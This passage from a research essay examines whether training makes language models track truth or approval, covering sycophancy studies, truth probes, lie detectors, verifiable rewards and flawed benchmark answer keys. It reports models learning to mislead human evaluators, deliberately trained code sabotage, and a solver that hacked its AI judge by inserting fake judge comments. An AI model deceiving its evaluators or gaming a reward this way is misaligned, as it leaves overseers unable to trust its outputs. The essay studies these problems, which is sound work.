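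Preferences may still be partly responsible. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, themselves trained on preferences, wrote much of the material for supervised fine-tuning, so approval may have shaped those examples indirectly. They also found that the preferred replies in each model's data were slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the network's internal states. As with Li and colleagues' models, training also failed to remove an existing fault, so users still received false answers.

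This changes Reynolds's account of how the problem arises more than the account of what the problem is. A model could learn to please users by imitating people who please each other, and its answers would still be wrong about the world. The change matters more for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by hiring better raters, since much of the problem may exist before their ratings have any effect.

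Developers also use models as judges, and the instructions given to these judges can affect how the trained model behaves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges instructed to prioritise values such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the judges prioritised the opposite value. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

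In a separate test of 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points. The models received no further training, so the same model can be more or less sycophantic depending on what it has just read about the user.

### Translating or simulating

All these studies measure models' outputs, so they can't show whether a model that gives Reply B has absorbed the myth or is, in Evans and colleagues' terms, being dishonest.

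Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explored a version of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have inferred this, but its owners see a diamond on the screen. They want to train a second part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

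The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases:

- A direct translator finds out what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the screen.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer when the screen shows what is really in the vault. After a theft that the screen doesn't show, the translator says no and the simulator says yes. If the owners unknowingly include some such thefts in the training data and label them "yes", training will favour the simulator over the translator.

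This is close to the contrast between tracking truth and tracking opinion, but it adds that a system whose reporter is a simulator can contain the right answer without ever giving it. An engineer who could read the AI's internal states directly might therefore recover the fact. But if training had led to what Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion, the falsehood would have replaced the fact inside the network too, and the engineer could not recover it.

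### What training changes inside the network

To look for such states, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activity. One common method feeds the network many true and false statements and records its internal state h for each. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

v = average h for true statements − average h for false statements

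A new statement scores high if the network's internal state when processing it lies far along the direction v, and researchers take a high score as a sign that the network represents the statement as true.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found the truth direction in Llama and Mistral models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two directions were very similar, and the researchers could use the original model's direction to influence how the assistant judged statements. So assistant training seems to leave the truth direction mostly intact, at least for simple statements about, for example, which country a city is in, though it considerably changed the direction linked to refusing harmful requests.

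This partly supports Coelho Mollo and Millière, since the internal states do carry information about whether statements are true. But the direction that carries this information was there before the model was trained on approval. So the finding gives more support to their more cautious claim, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough, than to the claim that human feedback supplies the function.

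*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares the information a model had about a subject with what it then told a user. The information was favourable, unfavourable or missing, and the researchers measured how closely the model's claims depended on it, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). After training for user satisfaction, this measure fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which the researchers used to estimate its beliefs, did not deteriorate in the same way. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. Supporting DeVilling's charge of indifference requires this kind of evidence, but multiple-choice answers are still outputs, so they show only indirectly what the model represents.

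*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used probes for a similar comparison across six model families. One task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text, but the models' own answers often did not, and some reversed them. Training as an assistant made the answers worse on average. In the two models that Laubrock traced stage by stage, most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning and little from preference training.

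Laubrock then swapped internal states between the earlier and later versions of the same model. Halfway through the network, swapping the states that represented the text did not affect the answers, but swapping the states at the question that followed transferred the whole change in answers. The later version apparently still had the information but used it differently.

Training can also improve how a model uses its internal representation of truth. Laubrock tested whether models could identify true statements that contained a negation, such as "The city of Paris is not in Brazil." Probes could detect the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several of the original models did not use this information in their answers. Assistant training largely corrected this. Training can therefore make a model's answers reflect what it represents or stop reflecting it, and a fairly small signal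 may be enough to determine which. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one training run, the model got better at judging newspapers and textbooks but reversed its answers about chat messages.

These results support Reynolds's warning that a system can contain information without its answers depending on it. They also partly support the truth-directed view, because training in the negation test strengthened the effect of a truth-related state on the answer. They don't bear much on whether models assert anything, because Hattangadi and Schoubye could accept that a network's states vary with the truth and still deny that it intends its words to mean anything.

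Two papers examine the internals of models that give sycophantic replies. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. The parts of the network most closely involved attend to the user's disagreement. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses the internal states of models that reason step by step to predict how far each is leaning towards a user's wrong answer, explaining 74% of the variation in one model. Both results show that the network encodes social pressure, but they don't show that it retains a belief in the right answer while giving way.

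Sycophancy may not have a single mechanism. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) describes three modes of sycophancy that produce very similar text, but a simple classifier can tell them apart perfectly using the network's internal states. The study covered 948 situations, which would be easy to separate in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the result is impressive only if the classifier also works on situations it hasn't seen.

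### What a probe measures

A probe can fail even when a model's answers are clearly misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested a probe that had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. On wrong programs from the paper's own model, the probe did little better than guessing. Perhaps it measured the wrong thing. But the model may also not have represented its programs as wrong, since training rewards a convincing mistake whether or not the model represents it as a mistake.

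To study sycophancy in the strict sense, researchers have to rule out cases where the model doesn't know the right answer. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does this by keeping only facts that a very small model already gets right, on the assumption that larger models know them too. A probe for sycophancy may also have learned only to recognise agreement, so *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes training cases where the user was right and the model honestly agreed.

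Truth probes have a similar weakness. Researchers usually train them on statements where truth and common opinion coincide:

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Brazil | No | No |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | No | Yes |
| Goldfish can remember things for months | Yes | No |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two could be detecting either truth or what people accept. A model that represented only accepted opinion could still appear well informed about the locations of cities. Statements like the last two would distinguish between these possibilities, and they are also the cases where raters are likely to reward a falsehood.

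Some evidence suggests that models represent truth separately from popular belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines models playing characters from the past, using falsehoods that people of the time believed. The direction that separates what an era believed from what it didn't is nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so moving along one hardly changes the reading on the other. This would count against the view that models can't distinguish truth from consensus. However, according to the paper, the truth probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is. Well-supported claims are usually both, but so are popular myths.

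Philosophers have a more general worry about treating a successful probe as proof of belief. A probe shows that a state carries information, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account the state must also have the function of carrying it. Du and colleagues added or removed a state and saw the model's answers change. This is better evidence than decoding alone because it shows that the network uses the state, but it doesn't establish what training selected the state for.

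It is also unclear whose belief a probe should recover when a model can play many characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a model's "default belief", which is what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This works for testing whether a probe can recover that belief while the model plays another character, especially since the researchers discard any question the assistant gets wrong. But it can't show whether approval training has made the assistant dishonest. If training had taught the assistant to tell everyone that people use only ten percent of their brains, that claim would count as its default belief even if the network represented it as false.

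A proper test of a lie detector requires models known to believe the opposite of what they say, and researchers have often used models that may not. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. They tested four detectors on these models and on 31 open models instructed to lie. Among the models instructed to lie, the detectors worked better on the more capable ones. But the researchers concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A developer who finds Reply B in a chatbot's output can show that it is false much more easily than they can show that the model knew it was false.

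## Rewarding outputs that pass a check

A developer who doubts that raters can tell right answers from wrong ones can use a verifier to set the reward instead. A verifier is a check that scores an output by a criterion other than approval, for example by running a program or comparing an answer with a known one. Training a model this way is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Rewarding correctness has shown some promise, since it made the models that had learned to mislead their evaluators more accurate. In the standard form of RLVR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

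The formula for the best policy still applies. More optimisation pressure makes passing outputs more common but doesn't favour one passing output over another. Under very strong pressure, the share of true outputs therefore approaches

p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

where p is the starting model's rate of true outputs, a is the share of its true outputs that pass, and b is the share of its false outputs that pass. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, and a set of tests passes 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Strong training raises the share of correct programs to about 67%, and further pressure can't raise it any more. But a pass/fail reward can't cause the kind of reversal that the charming replies caused, because no false output can earn more than a pass.

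This result depends on a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some developers, including Damani and colleagues, leave the penalty out, and then the model can shift towards whichever passing outputs are easiest to learn.

### What each check depends on

A proof checker confirms that each line of a proof written in a formal language is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and that the last line is the statement to be proved. Unless the checker has a bug, the reward depends on a mathematical fact, whether or not anyone finds the proof convincing. However, someone has to translate the original claim into the formal language. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but she forgets to require that p be larger than n and writes "For every number n, there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime." The model can use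 p = 3 every time, since 3 and 5 are both prime. The checker is right to accept this proof, but if the model then tells her it has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, the proof doesn't support that claim.

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the required one. The reward depends on the results of these tests, while a claim such as "This function identifies leap years" covers every year. A function that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year gets 2023, 2024 and 2028 right but 1900 and 2100 wrong. More tests would be more likely to catch such errors, but a program that stores the answers to the tests would still get the same reward as one that works.

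A search system retrieves passages about the question, and a second model estimates whether they support the reply. The reward depends on both the content of the passages and the second model's estimate. If the search returns a self-help page that repeats the ten-percent myth, Reply B will probably pass and Reply A will fail.

With a forecast, the developers have to wait. Suppose a model gives a probability q that it will rain tomorrow. The next day they look at a rain gauge and apply the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). If the real chance of rain is p, the average penalty is

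p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and it is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The reward depends on the weather, which no rater could have looked up when the model answered. But a single outcome says little about whether a probability was right. If it rains on a day when the chance was 10%, a model that gave 90% earns more than one that gave 10%, and only an average over many forecasts corrects this. The gauge may also stay dry while it rains across town. And some forecasts affect their own outcomes, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

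### Rewarding accurate confidence

A pass/fail reward encourages guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess is worthwhile even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues have the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and they subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For an answer with a chance p of being correct, the average reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its real chance of being correct.

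Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Not every proper scoring rule works as the penalty. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer scores when the model states zero confidence in it.

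Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require information from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were correct.

| | Before training | Pass/fail reward | Reward with confidence |
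|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same kind of question | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Correct, six other test sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other test sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The pass/fail reward made the model's confidence less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, even though it rewarded only correct answers. The reward that included confidence did much better, but its average error of 21 percentage points is still large. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence that a model states while reasoning.

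This training deals with much of DeVilling's complaint about the model that answered every trivia question in the same flat tone, and it doesn't need raters who can recognise justified confidence. It rewards truth to the extent that the reference answers are true, and it also rewards the model for accurately estimating how likely its answers are to match them.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards abstention more directly. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and an abstention earns 0. A guess with a chance p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so it is better than abstaining only if p is above 50%. More generally, if abstaining earns a, guessing is better when p is above (1 + a)/2.

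They tried several values of a with Llama 3.1 8B, which answered factual questions with the help of retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | A guess is worthwhile above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
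| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results move in the direction the formula predicts. They also show that someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which the facts don't settle. Wei and colleagues prefer 0 because it gives the best score when a wrong answer cancels out a right one, but a hospital might reasonably prefer +0.5.

How much of the improvement is truth and how much is silence depends on whether the model has documents to use. Without them, training cut the same model's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% on average across four test sets, but its right answers also fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. So it had learned when to stop guessing, and it knew no more than before. This is still valuable, and a model that Wei and colleagues trained with RLHF for comparison did worse than the untrained one, with 57.8% wrong and 20.7% right. (With documents,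 the RLHF model did somewhat better than the untrained one.)

Evans and colleagues warned that a system could count as truthful by saying nothing, and one of Wei and colleagues' experiments came close to this. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to compare answers with the reference. When they used a simple rule instead, the trained model abstained on the vast majority of questions. It answered only 3.6% of the questions wrong, but the published scores imply that it got almost none right. Presumably the rule rejected many correct answers because of their wording, which made abstaining the safest choice.

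### Rewarding agreement with the evidence

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) reward support from sources more than correct answers. They trained models to diagnose heart conditions from patient records and to answer bar exam questions. A separate, fixed model compared the reasoning in each answer with sections of the record or with retrieved documents, and scored it from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). The reward gives up to 1 point for matching the reference answer, 1 for using the right format and 2 for support from the evidence. In the right format, a list of diagnoses that is entirely wrong but fully supported therefore earns 3 points out of 4, while one that is entirely right but contradicted by the evidence earns 2.

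In cardiology, the smallest model's score for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5 out of 100. The share of its diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. In law, a slightly larger model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error, but the share of its correct answers that were supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%.

Tamo and colleagues also report a large drop in "hallucinations", meaning wrong answers that the evidence contradicts. This definition leaves out wrong answers that the evidence seems to support, and judging by their published figures, these became a larger share of the remaining errors. The share rose from about 16% before training to about 56% afterwards in law, and from about 60% to 81% in cardiology. A lawyer who treats supporting evidence as a sign that an answer is right would find the trained model's remaining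 mistakes harder to catch.

This method mainly rewards agreement with a source. That is reasonable, because a doctor needs reasons she can check, not just a correct guess. But when Tamo and colleagues removed the reward for support and kept the one for correctness, the cardiology model's score was slightly higher, at 57.5. They acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether the evidence is right, so a model could give a well-supported but wrong answer based on an outdated guideline. The results still improved when a different model scored them, but by less.

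### Convincing a judge of the truth

Many tasks have no reference answers, so developers often use another language model as a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how this goes wrong. They used competition-style mathematics problems so that they could compare the judge's verdicts with the real answers. One model, the solver, wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged each one eight times. The solver's reward was the share of these verdicts in its favour, so it measured the judge's approval.

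The solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and it began to insert comments in its solutions as if the judge had written them. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. When the researchers asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, the solver learned to exploit it even faster.

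In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes the solver lost. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% when the solver's reward came from an answer checker. Accuracy in the debate version also stayed near its peak. A developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so this stability may matter more than the two-point gain over the judge alone. But the stability depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments.

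Kenton and colleagues then asked whether the critic could have done better. They kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, using the real answers in two different ways:

- Matching the truth: the critic earned reward when its own verdict on a solution was correct.
- Convincing the judge: the critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading the critic's argument.

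The critic learned to match the truth reasonably well. It learned to convince the judge of the truth only slowly.

This contrast shows that the model could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so lack of ability can't fully explain why the critic stopped improving in the debates. It also shows that a reward can depend on the truth and still be hard to learn from if it also depends on someone else's approval, so even critics with perfect information would be limited by their judge.

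The study doesn't establish why convincing the judge was so hard. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its first assessment. Another possibility is that the critic could often detect that an answer was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Collecting more verdicts on each argument would help separate these explanations, because it would reduce noise but wouldn't make the judge more likely to change its assessment. Kenton and colleagues also warn that the two rewards aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ.

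The answer checker also had a weakness, in that the gap between the solver's reward on training problems and its lower reward on new ones was larger with the checker than with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a model may generalise more easily from learning to fool a judge than from learning to solve problems correctly.

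### When the checking stops

An error can change what the model learns while a verifier is running, so Reynolds accepts that the training loop can have corrective control over whatever the verifier covers. These corrections strengthen the finished model's derivative answerability because they depend on an independent target and not just on approval. But a model without tools can't learn of a tax threshold that changes after training, however accurate the verifier is.

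For that, the model needs a source of information when someone uses it. Reynolds describes what the common additions can provide and how each can fail:

- Retrieval gives the model access to records. The search index may be out of date, the system may cut a document in half, or it may find a passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.
- Tools such as calculators, databases and instruments add calculation or measurement, but only if the model calls the right one and uses the result.
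- Code execution lets the model run a program, read the error message and revise the program. This can repair a new mistake, though only one that the run exposes.

A model can also appear to use these things when they contribute nothing. Reynolds calls such use decorative. For example, the model might search for the new threshold, cite the page and still give the figure from its training.

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that models do best with both training and access to documents. Giving the untrained Llama model documents raised its right answers from 32.1% to 37.7% on average, but also raised its wrong answers from 53.1% to 54.1%. For the model trained with the three-level reward, documents raised right answers from 31.0% to 44.4% and reduced wrong ones from 20.5% to 18.8%. So training against reference answers can teach a model to make better use of documents, including those written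 after training ended.

### Whether a verifier is only another rater

People write verifiers and choose which one to use. Someone who thinks feedback determines what is correct could therefore argue that a verifier only records its author's approval in advance.

Rewarding outputs that pass a check sometimes amounts to rewarding agreement with the person who wrote the check. Suppose a programmer believes that 1900 was a leap year and writes a unit test that requires this result. The test will fail a correct program and pass one that shares her mistake. Training on the test teaches the model her opinion, just as it would if she had rated the programs by hand. The same is true of a mistake in an answer key. The concern also applies to some extent when the verifier is itself a trained model, such as one that scores how well evidence supports a claim, because its verdicts depend on what its own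 training rewarded.

But consider a check whose author doesn't know the result. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. Nearly two centuries later, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Euler could have written the verifier, since it only has to multiply and add. It would have accepted these numbers even though he was sure that no such numbers existed. If he had instead rated replies from memory, he would probably have marked down any reply that claimed they did. With the verifier, he would have chosen the question and the method, but his opinion couldn't have affected the result.

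Verifiers differ in how much their verdicts depend on what their authors believe. When a test contains the expected result, the author's belief determines the verdict almost completely. When a test compresses a file, restores it and compares the copy with the original, the program can fail even if the author was confident it worked. Similarly, a forecaster's employer can choose the question and the rain gauge but not the weather. A verifier that could return a result its author would have bet against is more than just another rater, even though a person wrote it.

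### Claims without a verifier

A verifier needs a criterion that someone can apply during training, and many ordinary assertions have none. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Even in mathematics, their checker checked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could pass.

Claims can be hard to check for several reasons. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it omits, and deciding what mattered takes judgment. Some facts can't be recovered, such as what was said in an unrecorded conversation a century ago. Others become known too late, since a lab can't wait forty years to score a forecast about pensions. No one can observe what would have happened if a patient had taken a different drug, though trials with other patients can provide evidence. The best available check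 on the tone of the letter to a colleague is to ask suitable readers. In the case of the woman who read her sister's diary, people don't agree on what a check should measure. Developers who train models on claims like these still have to rely on the judgments of people, or of models standing in for them.

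## Whether the judge also depends on approval

Anyone who calls Reply B false is making a judgment, as the raters who preferred it were. Perhaps judging a model "against the facts" only replaces the raters who trained it with another group whose opinions we happen to prefer.

### A regress of verdicts

Suppose a fact-checker marks Reply B as false. She relied on a textbook rather than examining brains herself, and the textbook's author relied on research that journals accepted because referees approved of it. If she doubts the referees, she can ask other neurologists, but that only gives her more opinions. She could ask for a brain scan, but someone has to interpret it. Even an automatic check depends on someone deciding that it checks the right thing. Ancient sceptics raised a similar difficulty about knowledge in general. We need a criterion to settle a dispute, and we seem to need another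 to defend that criterion.

The people who judge a language model's assertions can be the same people whose approval it was trained on. A lab might hire a crowdworker to compare replies for training and later to grade a test of truthfulness. If her comparisons are evidence only of what she approves of, it is hard to see how her grades could be evidence of the facts.

The objection is right that any judge can be wrong, and that we can't check one without relying on another. Its mistake is to treat evidence that a claim is true as what makes the claim true. Suppose a doctor looks at an X-ray and says that a patient's wrist is broken, and a colleague and a specialist both agree. Their verdicts are evidence, and the patient could keep collecting more indefinitely. But the claim is true because the bone is cracked, and it was cracked before any of the doctors looked.

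The crowdworker's two jobs also differ in what should happen when she is wrong. On Monday her choice sets the reward whether or not she is right, but on Tuesday her verdict is an estimate of whether a reply is true, so if the lab discovers a mistake, it has a reason to discard the verdict. This difference matters in practice only if people can catch judges' mistakes, and recent audits of the tests that researchers use to compare language models suggest that they can.

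### Mistakes in the answer key

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 had errors. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the set.

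Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Presumably some of the answers marked wrong had been right, although repairing or removing impossible problems would also raise scores.

Someone can catch such an error by doing the arithmetic. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited another test, Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). It omits (9, 2), which also works because mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, or 5 × 17. OpenAI's model GPT-5 had given a general rule that covers this pair, but a smaller model acting as judge marked the answer wrong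 because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct.

The mathematicians could find the mistake in the key because the problem is about which numbers divide which, and the key was only somebody's attempt to report that. If "correct" just meant "matches the key", the key couldn't contain a mistake for an audit to find.

Programming benchmarks usually have no answer key, but their tests can contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a bug in a real program, then checks its repair with tests the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and it kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of these, which one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem,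 and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, the share for the whole set is probably lower, but it would still be about 16% even if the other 362 problems were perfect.

In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A working repair that uses another name therefore fails.

The new audit found about 82 flawed problems that three experts had let through. If each expert missed a given flaw 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. If one objection was enough to exclude a problem, only about 14 would then have survived even if all 1,699 had been flawed. The later reviewers may have been stricter, but the earlier ones probably also tended to miss the same flaws, since it is hard to imagine every valid repair before seeing what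 models write.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. They formed their own view before looking at the automatic analysis, which makes the agreement between the two reviews more informative. But neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter didn't flag, so they could have missed flaws there.

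### Whether a correction is only a later agreement

A defender of the consensus theory could say that nobody in these stories compared an answer with reality. One group agreed on an answer key, and a later group agreed on a different one. On this view, we call the change a correction because we side with the later group.

The later group can be wrong too, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw its recommendation. But if we accept this reply, we can't distinguish a correction from any other change of mind. Suppose the people who maintain Omni-MATH added (9, 2) to the key this year and agreed to delete it next year. The deletion would be a mistake even though it was the later agreement, because 17 would still divide 85.

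The reply also gets the explanation backwards. One of FrontierMath's public example problems contained a formula that made no sense. In a discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader says he noticed this and reported it, apparently before anyone else had. The problem's author thanked him and fixed it. The reviewers had passed the problem, so at least in that sense the agreement was against the reader when he noticed the error, and the author came to agree with him because the formula was nonsense.

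A consensus theorist might reasonably say that the better agreement is the one that takes more evidence into account, but would then have to explain what the evidence is evidence for. If it is evidence for what people will agree on, a survey of mathematicians' moods would be as relevant as a proof whenever it predicted their agreement equally well.

The consensus reply is stronger for the programming tests. Whether a task is "broken" depends partly on what a competent engineer could reasonably infer from its description, and so partly on engineers themselves. This may be one reason the engineers found more broken tasks than the agents did. But whether a repair crashes when run isn't a matter of interpretation.

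### What makes one judge better placed than another

Even if every judge is fallible, we need a reason to prefer some to others. Two features that Reynolds looks for in an arrangement, target access and independence, matter for judges too. It also matters whether someone can later discover that the judge was wrong. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another.

| Judge | How the facts reach the judge | Errors the judge may share with the model | How a mistake could come to light |
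|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters without sources | Memory | Popular misconceptions | Another rater disagrees, if the lab looks into disagreements |
| Experts | Study, measurement, proof | Errors common in the field's literature | Other experts ask for reasons |
| Checkers who search | Documents | Errors on pages that the model also learned from | Anyone can read the source |
| Model judges | Training text, plus any key or documents | Errors from similar training text | Someone compares the verdicts with an outside check |

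Crowd raters can judge everyday facts well, but those with little time often accept convincing mistakes. Searching helps only if they find a good source. A fact-checker who searches can at least record which page she used, so that a colleague can notice if it was the wrong one.

Model judges are cheap, so researchers have tested how well they can replace people. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human judges on 20 datasets. For verdicts that fall into categories, they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

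κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters because two judges who each call 90% of replies true at random will agree 82% of the time, even though their κ will be 0. GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, averaged only 0.28, but its scores varied widely between datasets. It scored 0.72 on one dataset about whether summaries were faithful to their sources, almost the same as an individual person's agreement with the human majority (0.74), and 0.01 on medical safety. These are 2024 models, and current ones may do better.

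For judgments on a scale, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up. They also warn that a model and a person can agree because they have similar biases. A high agreement score would then be evidence that a model could replace the raters, but not that either was right.

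Ballon and colleagues compared Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade these problems, with GPT-5 mini. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements and set aside 14 because the test itself was at fault. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to determine whether two expressions were equivalent. That rate applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed, but Omni-Judge's errors were common enough to affect which of five leading models came first. For all five, the judges' scores differed most on the hardest problems.

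Two model judges can also agree and both be wrong. On 28 problems that had lost their diagrams, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On the problem whose answer key omitted (9, 2), Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's correct answer, but for the wrong reasons. So a correct verdict in one case is weak evidence that we should rely on the judge in the next.

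We also shouldn't simply rank experts above models. The experts who reviewed FrontierMath missed many errors that an AI-assisted review later helped to find, and the mathematicians in Ballon and colleagues' study consulted several models about the hardest cases. People and models may do better together than alone, mainly where they make different mistakes.

### How scoring creates another target

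Even a perfect answer key doesn't determine how many points each answer should earn. Epoch AI explains that models taking FrontierMath are told they will get 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none. Like a pass/fail reward in training, this gives guessing a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring encourages models to make things up. As Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni summarise the argument in *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), tests that force binary responses inadvertently train models to guess. A test score can have this effect even if it isn't part of the training reward. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* points out that developers rely on scores when they decide what to fund and release. Models that guess may therefore be more likely to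 be chosen.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model wins by 64 points to 60, although it also gave users 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

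p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer costs 3 points, so the guesser in the example would score −44 and the more cautious model would still score 60. As with Wei and colleagues' reward for abstaining, someone has to choose the threshold.

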